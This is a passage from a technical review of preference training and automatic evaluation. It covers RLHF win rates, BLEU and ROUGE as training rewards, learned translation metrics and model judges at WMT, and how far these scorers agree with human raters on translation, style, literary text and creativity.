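In this experiment, training did not make up for a large difference in size, although it had for InstructGPT. By GPT-5.2's judgement, the trained model still lost to the larger untrained versions, although its win rate rose from 12.1% to 40.0% against the version with 8 billion parameters and from 1.8% to 27.9% against the one with 14 billion. These versions were much stronger opponents than GPT-3 because they could already follow instructions.

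### What a higher win rate may reflect

When raters prefer a preference-trained model to a supervised baseline, the reason may be a better training objective, more human data, or a closer fit to those raters' tastes.

The experiments on instructions and long answers can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of more human data. InstructGPT learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts that its supervised baseline never used, and WebGPT's reward model was trained on 16,000 comparisons that its baseline didn't use. Neither baseline got an equal amount of extra human work, and the original experiment on Reddit summaries has the same weakness.

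Uhlig and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues provide better evidence for the objective, because people found the outputs better even though neither team collected new human data for training. Uhlig and colleagues also found that a separate English–German model predicted its original training translations less well after preference training (perplexity rose from 7.2 to 9.4), while its scores on learned metrics improved. Imitating those translations more closely would therefore not have made it a better translator. Collections of translations from the web include mismatched sentences and poor machine output.

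The translations into Latvian show how this can work. Latvian rules require foreign names to be respelled, so "Carolyn Wilson" becomes "Karolīna Vilsona". The NVIDIA model respelled names only occasionally before preference training and almost always afterwards. The preference training included no Latvian, so the model must already have learned the rule from its original data. Training on comparisons in other languages apparently made it favour the habits of good translators over those of bad ones.

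*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared training objectives. Learning from ranked outputs worked much better than imitation and often improved faster as models grew, while learning only to sort outputs into good and bad worked about as well as imitation. The difference suggests that information about relative quality is valuable in itself.

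There is also clear evidence that models' outputs come to reflect raters' tastes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, followed by a list of factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Raters who follow the same instructions in the evaluation may reward this hedging again. The researchers state that they trained the model on the preferences of a particular group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, guided by OpenAI's instructions.

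New raters reduce this problem only if their tastes differ from the old raters' tastes. Christiano and colleagues' hidden scores avoid it. Professional translators who mark specific errors have less room for personal taste than raters who choose the output they like.

### Losses in accuracy and variety

People can prefer a model's responses to open-ended requests even when the model has become worse at tasks with a checkable answer. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and French–English translation.

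Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, which barely affected raters' preferences. The revised model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward much more and never fully restored the reading scores.

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. It lowered the average score of their small models across seven benchmarks. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt included no examples, and did about as well as before when it included some. RLHF on conversations also made models already trained on code better at programming. Preference training can therefore reduce performance on checkable tasks, but it does not always do so.

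Variety is harder to protect because a win rate doesn't measure it. A rater who compares two stories can't tell that the model gives nearly everyone the same plot. Reinforcement learning also tends to reduce variety. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, a difference that may be only noise. With β at 0.05, the ideal result of training multiplies that story's relative likelihood by e², or 7.4, so the model would write it 88% of the time.

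Motwani and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less diverse, citing work by Kirk and others on the effects of RLHF. They tracked entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's choice of the next token is. The model kept 73% of its original entropy when trained with a fixed rubric and 93% when trained with the changing rubric. With the fixed rubric, some of its stories became repetitive or included stray foreign words. Entropy is only a rough guide to variety, since a model can vary its wording and still repeat its plots.

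A loss of variety also makes further training less effective. Motwani and colleagues prove that choosing the better of two outputs with a judge raises average quality by:

gain = (average difference in quality between two outputs) × (judge's accuracy above 50%)

Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.05. If the model always writes equally good stories, the gain is zero, however skilled the judge is.

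The table lists the main comparisons by task. "Before" means the same model or system before the training in question.

| Study | Task | Feedback in training | Compared with | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Robot movement | Human comparisons | Training on the true score | True score | Nearly equal |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Instructions | Human rankings | Supervised baseline | Raters | Preferred 73% of the time |
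| Bai and colleagues | Conversation | Human comparisons | Professional writers | Crowdworkers | Preferred about 57% of the time |
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers | Human comparisons | Supervised baseline | Raters | Preferred 58% of the time (68% for best-of-64) |
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | English–French translation | BLEU | Before | Bilingual raters | 4.46 before, 4.44 after |
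| Uhlig and colleagues | Translation into Japanese and Lithuanian | Learned metric | Before | Professional translators | Error scores 17% and 21% lower |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Images | Model judge with a rubric | Before | GenEval (automatic) | 0.66 before, 0.80 after |
| Motwani and colleagues | Short stories | Model judge with changing rubrics | Before | Three professional raters | Preferred 70.5% of the time |

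## Why BLEU can work when the references are strong

The Reddit experiments tested ROUGE with a single casual reference for each post. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, gave BLEU much better references and got very different results. BLEU predicted people's choices almost as well as good reward models did, and training on BLEU improved small models nearly as much as training on a reward model.

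### Agreement with people's choices

The team took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena for which a user had picked a winner, leaving out very short or very long texts. Nine language models then answered the same requests to provide references, and the team treated the answer with the higher BLEU score in each pair as the predicted winner.

| Judge | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |
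| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters | 60.9% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but its detailed results give 77.6%.) With this many pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Chance could therefore explain part of BLEU's deficit against the reward models, but not its 9-point lead over the length rule.

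On the Reddit summaries, ROUGE agreed with raters only about 57% of the time. Some of the difference is because the Chatbot Arena pairs are easier. They compare different models, unlike the Reddit pairs, and even the length rule does better on them. But ROUGE had no clear lead over the length rule on Reddit, and the references are the most likely reason that BLEU has a clear lead over it on Chatbot Arena. ROUGE-L also did about as well as BLEU on Chatbot Arena.

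Agreement rose as the team added references, but the number of references may not fully explain the increase, because their quality changed too. The two-reference version used Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and the team added Claude only in the four-reference version. Five references beat the best single one by at most about 2 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, but its answers were worse references than Claude's. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers BLEU was judging, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. This difference may matter partly because of BLEU's brevity penalty, which makes the score mostly a measure of length when references are very long. An answer that is made 10% longer gains about 50% on the penalty term against a reference 4.5 times its length, but only 16% against one 1.6 times its length.

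Overlap with a good reference can reflect quality. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer the user preferred, like the reference, had a label for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. Its BLEU score was 0.18, against 0.10 for the other answer. BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same solution in many ways. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either alone, so each measures something the other misses.

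### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward, and compared it with the smaller reward model under the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each request, eight in this case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22, their advantages are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Multiplying every score by ten would not change these advantages. The low BLEU scores that are normal for open-ended text are therefore not a problem, as long as better answers score higher than worse ones.

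The requests came from a pool of 50,000, mostly writing tasks, that already had reference answers. The team trained on the 5,000 where the starting model's BLEU score was lowest. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then judged the trained models on four benchmarks. These are the averages out of 100:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
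| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. Random rewards added only 1 point, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the gain. BLEU did less well on the smaller Qwen model but slightly better than the reward model on Llama. Even on creative tasks, where a single reference should be most restrictive, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 with BLEU, close to its 67.2 with the reward model.

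The fourth row makes the result less surprising. Imitating the references for the same number of steps worked better than BLEU for both Qwen models, and about as well as the reward model for the larger one. The references evidently contained most of what these models needed to learn, and training with BLEU was one way for them to learn it.

The choice of requests also mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 requests, BLEU training on the hardest requests brought the larger Qwen model to 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random requests and 33.4 for the easiest, which is below where it started. The starting model could fail badly, as when it was asked for headlines about renewable energy and wrote a programming exercise with some stray Korean in it. An answer like that would score poorly against any sensible reference, so BLEU may be most useful for teaching a model the basics,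 and less useful once every answer is competent.

### Accuracy and human judgement

Chang and colleagues also checked the models' factual accuracy with VeriScore, an automatic tool that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence supporting each one. The model trained with BLEU scored higher than the one trained with the reward model on two sets of questions (89.0 to 87.0 and 54.2 to 50.5) and about the same on a third (60.5 to 60.7).

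These scores measure how many of an answer's claims have support, so a wrong answer can still score well. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, both models and a third trained by imitation named Kane Tanaka as of 2023, though she had died in 2022. In the reward-model version's answer, VeriScore marked the claim that she held the title in October 2023 as unsupported, then marked a slightly reworded version of the same claim as supported.

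In the human evaluation, two raters compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions. One found the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second rater preferred the reward model's version in 57 pairs and the BLEU version in at most 63. With more than six ties, that rater would have preferred the reward model's version more often. The raters were co-authors, though they didn't know which model had written which answer and hadn't seen the outputs before. They agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference). A large gap in quality is therefore unlikely, but the evaluation can't show that the two methods are equal.

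### Later tests

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, retested BLEU on the same Qwen models with references from GPT-4o-mini. The larger model's average over five benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU, 36.3 with imitation, 37.3 with a reward model and only 12.6 with random rewards. BLEU training clearly works, but it gave about 78% of the reward model's gain, compared with 89% in the original experiment. Jiang and colleagues drew their 10,000 requests at random instead of picking hard ones, which may explain the difference.

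The paper's own method scored highest, at 39.8. A language model lists the key points of a reference and picks a few keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the text. The reward depends on whether an answer contains these keywords in the right order, and on simple checks of length and formatting. On the smaller model, choosing the same share of words at random lowered the average from 31.1 to 27.0. Counting every word equally, as BLEU does, therefore lowers performance even when the reference is good. Using one reference instead of three lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

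A less controlled comparison went much worse for BLEU. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested the published BLEU-trained Qwen model on three chat benchmarks and one fiction benchmark, and it averaged 19.7 across the four. Their own model, trained from the same starting point with the reward model that Chang and colleagues used, averaged 30.3, or 35.3 when they trained it to reason before answering. The BLEU model beat both versions on one benchmark. But it was trained on different requests, with a limit on answer length only an eighth as high, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. The result does suggest that the reward model can produce better results than it did in Chang and colleagues' set-up.

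The clearest evidence on what BLEU and ROUGE lose comes from Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 requests, and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate them. The model then wrote five answers to each request, a scoring method picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. These are its scores against GPT-4's answers, with model judges:

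| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| Imitation, then a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |
| Imitation, then the model's own judgement | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Imitation, then its own judgement with the reference in view | 73.1 | 58.7 |

ROUGE improved on imitation, which supports the view that poor references caused much of the earlier trouble. But on AlpacaEval it added only 2.5 points, while a model judge given the same references added 19.2. The old and new results are consistent if overlap metrics need good references and, even then, capture only part of the useful information in them.

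Automatic rewards can also use a reference without counting shared words. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, groups BLEU with several other "reference-anchored" rewards. Some measure the probability that the model assigns to the reference after reasoning about the request. The plain probability is useless for long texts, because if each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole reference has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore considers the logarithm, averaged over tokens, which is −0.69 in this example. *RLPR* (2025) averages the tokens' probabilities, so that one unexpected synonym doesn't ruin the score. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, RLPR brought the larger Qwen model to 36.7, close to the reward model and well above BLEU.

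### Do the references pass on human preferences?

A sceptic could reply that BLEU works here because it indirectly measures judgements that human raters made earlier. Developers had already trained Claude and GPT-4o on human preferences, so these models write the kind of answer that people tend to choose. An answer that shares many phrases with theirs probably resembles theirs in other ways too.

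Chang and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 hard requests with references from different sources:

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Existing answers, partly by people | 45.3 |
| Existing answers plus four models | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
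| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The two sets that included human writing took the top two places, which would be odd if BLEU worked solely by reproducing the preferences that some models were trained on. However, people wrote just 45% of the answers in the full pool, and the share among the 1,000 hard requests may differ. Most of the rest came from models such as GPT-4. About 60% of the human answers came from FLAN's public language tasks, so not all are careful replies to open-ended requests. Nobody trained a model on the human answers alone, so BLEU could still work mostly by reproducing those preferences.

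If so, BLEU would still be useful to a developer. Claude's references for all 50,000 requests cost $237, or about half a cent each, while one human comparison costs an estimated $0.67. But BLEU's success would be poor evidence that a formula can replace human judgement, since the judgement would have gone into the references.

### The reference must beat the model

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used weaker references in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, taking them from Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and web documents. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions. Training it to imitate the references lowered the average score GPT-4 gave it from 3.59 to 2.59 out of 5. Training on ROUGE-L instead lowered the score to 3.37, while training on a small learned metric that compared answers with the same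 references raised it to 3.98.

Human ratings, given by four of the researchers, differed less. They averaged 3.21 out of 5 for the original model, 3.31 after training on ROUGE-L and 3.36 after training on the learned metric, though the share of answers rated at least 4 rose from 38% to 42% with ROUGE-L and 51% with the learned metric. Imitation also scored poorly with people, averaging 1.93. By these ratings, ROUGE-L did little harm, but a model that already wrote better than its references could learn little from it.

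The need for strong references limits how far the BLEU result extends. Chang and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, which had far better models to learn from, and a model judge provided most of the scores. A developer training the most capable model available has no better model to write the references. Skilled people could write them for some tasks, but for others the developer would have to judge the model's answers against each other, which BLEU can't do without a reference.

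## Learned metrics and model judges compared with people

The strongest automatic scorers are now learned metrics and model judges rather than BLEU and ROUGE. On some translation tests, they predict one group's ratings about as well as a second group of people does, but they do much worse on fiction. Most of the evidence comes from translation because WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, collects new human ratings each year and ranks automatic scorers by how well they predict those ratings.

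### How automatic scorers learn from people

A learned metric starts as a language model and trains on outputs that people have already rated. Training reduces the gap between its score and the human one, which developers commonly measure as:

loss = (metric's score − human score)²

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these metrics. COMET-22 takes the source, the translation and a reference as input, and was trained mainly on ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019. COMETKiwi-22 works similarly but without the reference. MetricX-25 was built from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and trained on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023.

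MetricX-25 was trained to predict two kinds of human score, and a label in its input specifies which one to predict. The first is an overall score that raters give a translation. For the second, called MQM, professionals mark every error, and the score is the sum of the errors' weights, usually 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. A lower MQM score is better.

A model judge gets instructions instead of training examples. Lavie and colleagues gave 12 general language models the same prompt, based on ESA, a scheme for human raters. An ESA rater highlights the errors in a translation, labels each as minor or major, and then gives an overall score from 0% to 100%, where 33% means "flawed" and 66% means "good". The prompt included no reference translation and no worked examples.

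Learned metrics and model judges both depend on human judgement. A learned metric is trained to predict past human ratings, while a model judge follows instructions written for human raters and has usually been trained on human preferences too. Researchers choose between scorers by comparing them with more human ratings, so a scorer that corrected a mistake shared by all the raters would appear less accurate.

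### The WMT contests

The 2025 contest covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts from news, short stories, video transcripts and social media posts.

For whole systems, the contest measured whether a scorer and the raters were equally confident that one system beats another. Each side's confidence is a p-value, and the result for a pair of systems is:

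agreement = 1 − |p(raters) − p(scorer)|

If the ratings give 0.02 and the scorer gives 0.30, the agreement is 0.72. The final figure is the average agreement over all pairs of systems. For single translations, the contest counted how often a scorer and a rater ranked two translations of the same text in the same order or both rated them equal.

The 2026 figures below are WMT's results for eight language pairs, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models. WMT changed its item-level measure to a correlation that year, so the two item-level columns aren't comparable.

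| Scorer | Type | 2025, systems | 2025, items | 2026, systems | 2026, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge | 0.85 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | Model judge | 0.83 | 0.35 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge | – | – | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| chrF (shared letter sequences) | Overlap metric | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| BLEU on word pieces | Overlap metric | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
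| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned metric, no reference | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source text | 0.51 | 0.19 | – | – |

Model judges were best at ranking systems in both years. Some learned metrics did surprisingly badly. Sentinel-src does not use the translation, so its 0.51 is a baseline, and COMETKiwi-22 was barely better in 2025. Overlap metrics beat COMET-22 at ranking systems in both years.

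Lavie and colleagues don't have a full explanation. They note that the 2025 texts were harder and longer than usual, and that the contest added many languages, including Maasai and Bhojpuri. A learned metric may be unreliable in languages that were absent from its training ratings, whereas counting shared letters works in any language that has a reference translation. Some translation systems had also optimised their output for learned metrics. When the organisers left these systems out, COMET-22 rose from 0.71 to 0.77, still slightly below chrF. Optimising for metrics can also distort contests between translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that did this, and said that human evaluation would replace it.

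References also affect the comparison. WMT (2026) announced that any references for 2026 would be machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. Overlap metrics may perform better when the reference began as machine output. However, they also did well in 2025, when professionals wrote the references from scratch.

The model judges' poor item-level results in 2025 may partly reflect how the contest counted ties. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so its 0.19 suggests that raters scored about 19% of pairs as equal. A judge that scores in round numbers will produce many more ties. Suppose raters tie 20 pairs out of 100 and a judge ties 50, with 12 in common. On the 42 pairs where both have a preference, the judge picks the raters' choice 34 times, or 81%, but its score is only (34 + 12)/100, or 46%. Metrics with finely graded scores avoid this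 problem because the calculation sets a threshold for each scorer below which a difference counts as a tie. With the new measure in 2026, model judges led on single translations as well, though the models had also improved.

### Ranking people alongside the metrics

People might do no better than an item-level figure of 0.55, even though it looks poor. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) checked this with seven WMT test sets for which several separate groups of professionals had rated the same translations. They treated one group's MQM scores as correct and ranked the other groups alongside the metrics. For five of the seven test sets, the table compares a leading metric with the human group that did best at ranking systems. The figures are percentages.

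| Test set | People, systems | Metric, systems | People, items | Metric, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 (BLEURT) | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| English–German, 2022 (MetricX-23) | 94.5 | 94.9 | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| English–German, 2023 (GEMBA-MQM) | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 (GEMBA-MQM) | 95.5 | 93.2 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 (CometKiwi-XXL) | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 67.2 |

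GEMBA-MQM is a prompted model, and the other three are learned metrics. People did clearly better than the metric in 2020. In 2022 and 2023, people and metrics were statistically tied at ranking systems. In 2024 the metric did better, though the people in that test used the quicker ESA scheme instead of MQM.

Proietti and colleagues have good reasons for thinking it is too early to claim that metrics have reached human parity. The item-level measure penalises people for giving whole numbers. Some of the human ratings may be careless, and the 2023 English–German set has only 145 texts. The translations may also be too similar to test the metrics well. A metric given only the translation, which therefore could not measure faithfulness to the source, ranked systems in the 2024 set about as well as the human group did. The remaining differences between the translations were probably small differences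 in fluency.

Their most basic objection is that a metric can outrank one group of human raters because its training fitted it to the habits of another group. If the MQM raters punish awkward phrasing more than most readers would, a metric trained on such ratings will match their scores more closely than an equally skilled new rater will. Its higher rank then shows that it predicts those raters' scores well, not that it judges translation better.

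### Tencent's test of its own scorer

Tencent compared a model judge with individual people more directly, using TransRubric, a scorer it built and also uses to rate its own translation models. TransRubric prompts a model to check a translation against a rubric, label each problem by type and severity, and give a mark out of 100. In this test, each mark was the average of those given by two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B.

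Ten professional annotators who had majored in English marked three translations of each of 217 texts, some from Chinese to English and some from English to Chinese, which gave 651 pairs to compare. English translation experts then revised the marks, and the average of the revised marks became the standard. TransRubric's ranking matched this standard in 59.91% of pairs, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. Three of the ten annotators scored higher than TransRubric, with 61.29%, 60.37% and 60.06%.

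As the report points out, the standard was built from the annotators' own marks, so it may favour them. Other features of the test favour TransRubric. It averaged the scores of two models, which reduces random error, while each annotator worked alone. If equal marks counted as misses, annotators would also have lost more pairs than a scorer that gives fractional marks. The annotators' average was so close to 50% that either these pairs must have been very hard to separate or the marking must have been very noisy. TransRubric is apparently about as good as a fairly strong single annotator at this task, but the test doesn't show that it could replace the experts who revised the marks.

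The report also found that TransRubric was far more consistent than the annotators. Marks for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten runs of the scorer and 15.6 points across the ten annotators. However, ten runs of one program are not comparable to ten different people, and a scorer that repeated the same mistake every time would have a standard deviation of zero.

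The rubric itself added little. On the WMT 2026 data, TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge averaged 0.832 across the two measures, compared with 0.830 for the top-ranked official submission, which used the same model.

### Errors that model judges miss

A model and a person can agree on a translation's overall score but disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models follow the same schemes as professional annotators. The study, from Apple, doesn't cover the strongest judges of late 2026.

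The researchers used WMT data from 2023 to measure how much two sets of error marks overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. For major errors, Gemini matched people almost as well as people matched each other (0.43 against 0.45). For minor errors, it matched people only about half as well as they matched each other (0.17 against 0.33), and the other models were no better. This gap matters more as translation improves, because good systems mostly differ in minor errors.

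The worst failure involved Egyptian Arabic, where agreement between models and people was negative. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety that the task required. The instructions required a score of zero for such translations. People consistently gave that score, but the models gave high marks because the meaning was accurate.

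Across 44 combinations of language pair and type of text from WMT 2025, Gemini's ratings agreed with human ratings significantly more than the human ratings agreed with each other in 8, and significantly less in 20. The other three models did worse. But even agreement between people was usually low. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human annotation barely agreed, while Gemini's ratings matched one round much better than the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest comparing human ratings with a model's in this way to find faulty human ratings.

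### Style

Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, studied tasks that call for a particular style as well as accurate content. They had models rewrite one text in the style of another, for instance an encyclopedia passage in the style of a product review. Their dataset has 10,038 items in ten languages, with two rewrites of each. Three people rated every rewrite for style, factual accuracy, usefulness and "leakage", meaning unwanted content from the style example.

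Of the 32 automatic scorers tested, model judges correlated best with people's ratings on all four scales. The researchers then calibrated each scorer by training a regression to predict those ratings from its output. On new items, simple measures based on text overlap or embeddings predicted the style ratings at least as well as the strongest judges.

Calibration can help because a raw score correlates well with quality only if it rises steadily with it. For example, a rewrite that shares very few words with the style example may have ignored the style, while one that shares very many may have copied the content. A suitable regression can give the highest scores to rewrites between these extremes. But fitting it requires human ratings for the same task, so a calibrated formula depends on people as much as a learned metric does.

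Single scorers were weak on style, and combining several roughly doubled the performance of the best single scorer. Raters agreed fairly well on style (an alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect), so disagreement among them doesn't explain the weakness.

### Literary translation

The clearest conflict between readers and automatic scorers comes from Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*. They hired 15 keen readers, who reported reading 12 to 120 books a year, and chose 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Each reader read the opening of two novels, about 8,000 words, in both a published human translation and a machine translation. After a day's break, the readers compared the two versions again in passages of about 300 words.

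Two readers judged each book. Readers preferred to continue with the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could be due to chance. In the passage comparisons, they chose it 522 times out of 772 (68%), a significant difference. They rated the human versions as smoother and more publishable. They often found the machine versions readable too, and were fairly or very willing to read on in 54% of cases, compared with 66% for the human versions.

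Every automatic metric tested, including model judges, favoured the machine translations. A metric that was insensitive to literary quality would probably split its choices, so this result suggests a bias towards something in the machine versions.

The way the researchers made the machine translations may have contributed. Two AI agents translated each excerpt in pieces. Automatic reviews checked every piece for accuracy and literary quality, and pieces with serious faults went back for revision. Unlike the human translations, the machine translations had therefore been revised over several rounds to satisfy model judges. Other model judges may well favour the same features.

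Readers were biased too, and tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. But they identified the machine translation correctly in only 17 of 30 cases, so this bias can't easily explain the 68% preference for the human version.

### Creativity

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared the scores that people, formulas and a model judge gave to 200 short stories. People wrote 100 of them for WritingPrompts, a collection of stories from Reddit, and five language models wrote the rest. Human raters and the judge scored each story from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and originality, without being told who had written it.

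The seven formulas used no reference and measured properties such as the variety of words or how much a story's phrases resemble existing text. Most of their correlations with human ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2. One formula, the Creativity Index, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. The highest correlation for any formula was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how elaborate people found a story.

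The model judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. People's ratings did not differ significantly, with averages of 3.27 and 3.16. Because the judge gave all the AI stories the same mark, its scores couldn't be used to rank them. Asking it to choose between two stories might have worked better, because it couldn't have given both full marks.

On the human stories alone, where a preference for AI writing can't affect the order, the judge's rank correlation with people was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, which is no better than guessing. Without ties, a correlation of 0.23 on this scale would mean the judge put about 62% of pairs in the same order as people did. Even an ideal judge would fall well short of 100%, because people disagree with each other about creativity.

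### Errors, voice and originality

Automatic scorers do best where quality mostly means the absence of serious errors, and worst where it means voice or originality. Errors may be easier to score because they usually sit in a few words, and a scorer can find them by comparing the output with the source. Professionals have also marked errors in many thousands of translations, which provide training data for learned metrics. A novelist's voice may be harder to score because it develops over many pages, often through choices that a typical writer would not make.

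Model judges seem to penalise such choices. Tutone and colleagues measured how unexpected each story's words were to the model that acted as judge. The more unexpected the words, the lower the judge tended to score the story on all 11 qualities, including novelty and originality. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of translated memes, cites similar research on translation, which found that metrics that work without a reference give higher scores to literal versions of idioms and that model judges may mark down creative solutions in literature. For example, the French idiom "poser un lapin à quelqu'un" means "to stand someone up", but a metric with this bias could give a higher score to the literal translation, "to put down a rabbit for someone".

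Some results don't fit a simple division between errors and voice. All four judges in the Apple study missed the use of the wrong kind of Arabic, which is plainly an error. In the same study, Gemini did relatively well on literary texts. It agreed with people significantly more than they agreed with each other in 4 of 12 language pairs, and significantly less in 6. For news, its agreement was significantly higher in 1 of 14 pairs and significantly lower in 6. But those raters were marking errors in short extracts, while Ferstler and colleagues asked readers which version they would rather keep reading. The question people are asked may matter more than whether the text is literature.

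Model judges can also be useful for fiction. When Motwani and colleagues rewarded a small model for stories that a model judge preferred, professional raters liked the results better too. All the stories in that training came from the same model, so a bias towards AI writing could do little harm. Such a bias has the greatest effect when human text is compared with AI text, as in the literary translation study and most of the creativity results.

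People judge professional work partly on its errors and partly on taste. On GDPval's professional tasks, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the specialists almost as often as they agreed with one another. Such a grader can be useful for tracking a model's progress between human evaluations. But an average over many occupations could hide some where the grader does much worse, just as an average over languages could hide poor performance on one such as Egyptian Arabic.

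## When a metric beats a small sample of human judgements

People can rate only a limited number of outputs, and a small sample of ratings can rank the wrong system first by chance. In the 2020 WMT contest, the first human evaluation of two translation systems disagreed with most metrics about which was better, but a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia (2021) offer a statistical explanation in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (NLG is natural language generation). The average of human ratings is unbiased but noisy, while the average of a metric's scores is biased but varies less. With few ratings, the noise can cause more error than the bias.

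### Noise and bias

Wei and Jia define a system's true quality as the average score people would give its outputs if they could make infinitely many judgements. If μ(A) and μ(B) are the true qualities of two systems, the true gap is:

δ = μ(A) − μ(B)

A developer choosing between the systems mainly needs the sign of δ, which is positive if A is better. With n ratings per system, the best available estimate is the difference between the two average ratings. It is as likely to be too high as too low, and its typical error is:

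standard error = σ × √(2/n)

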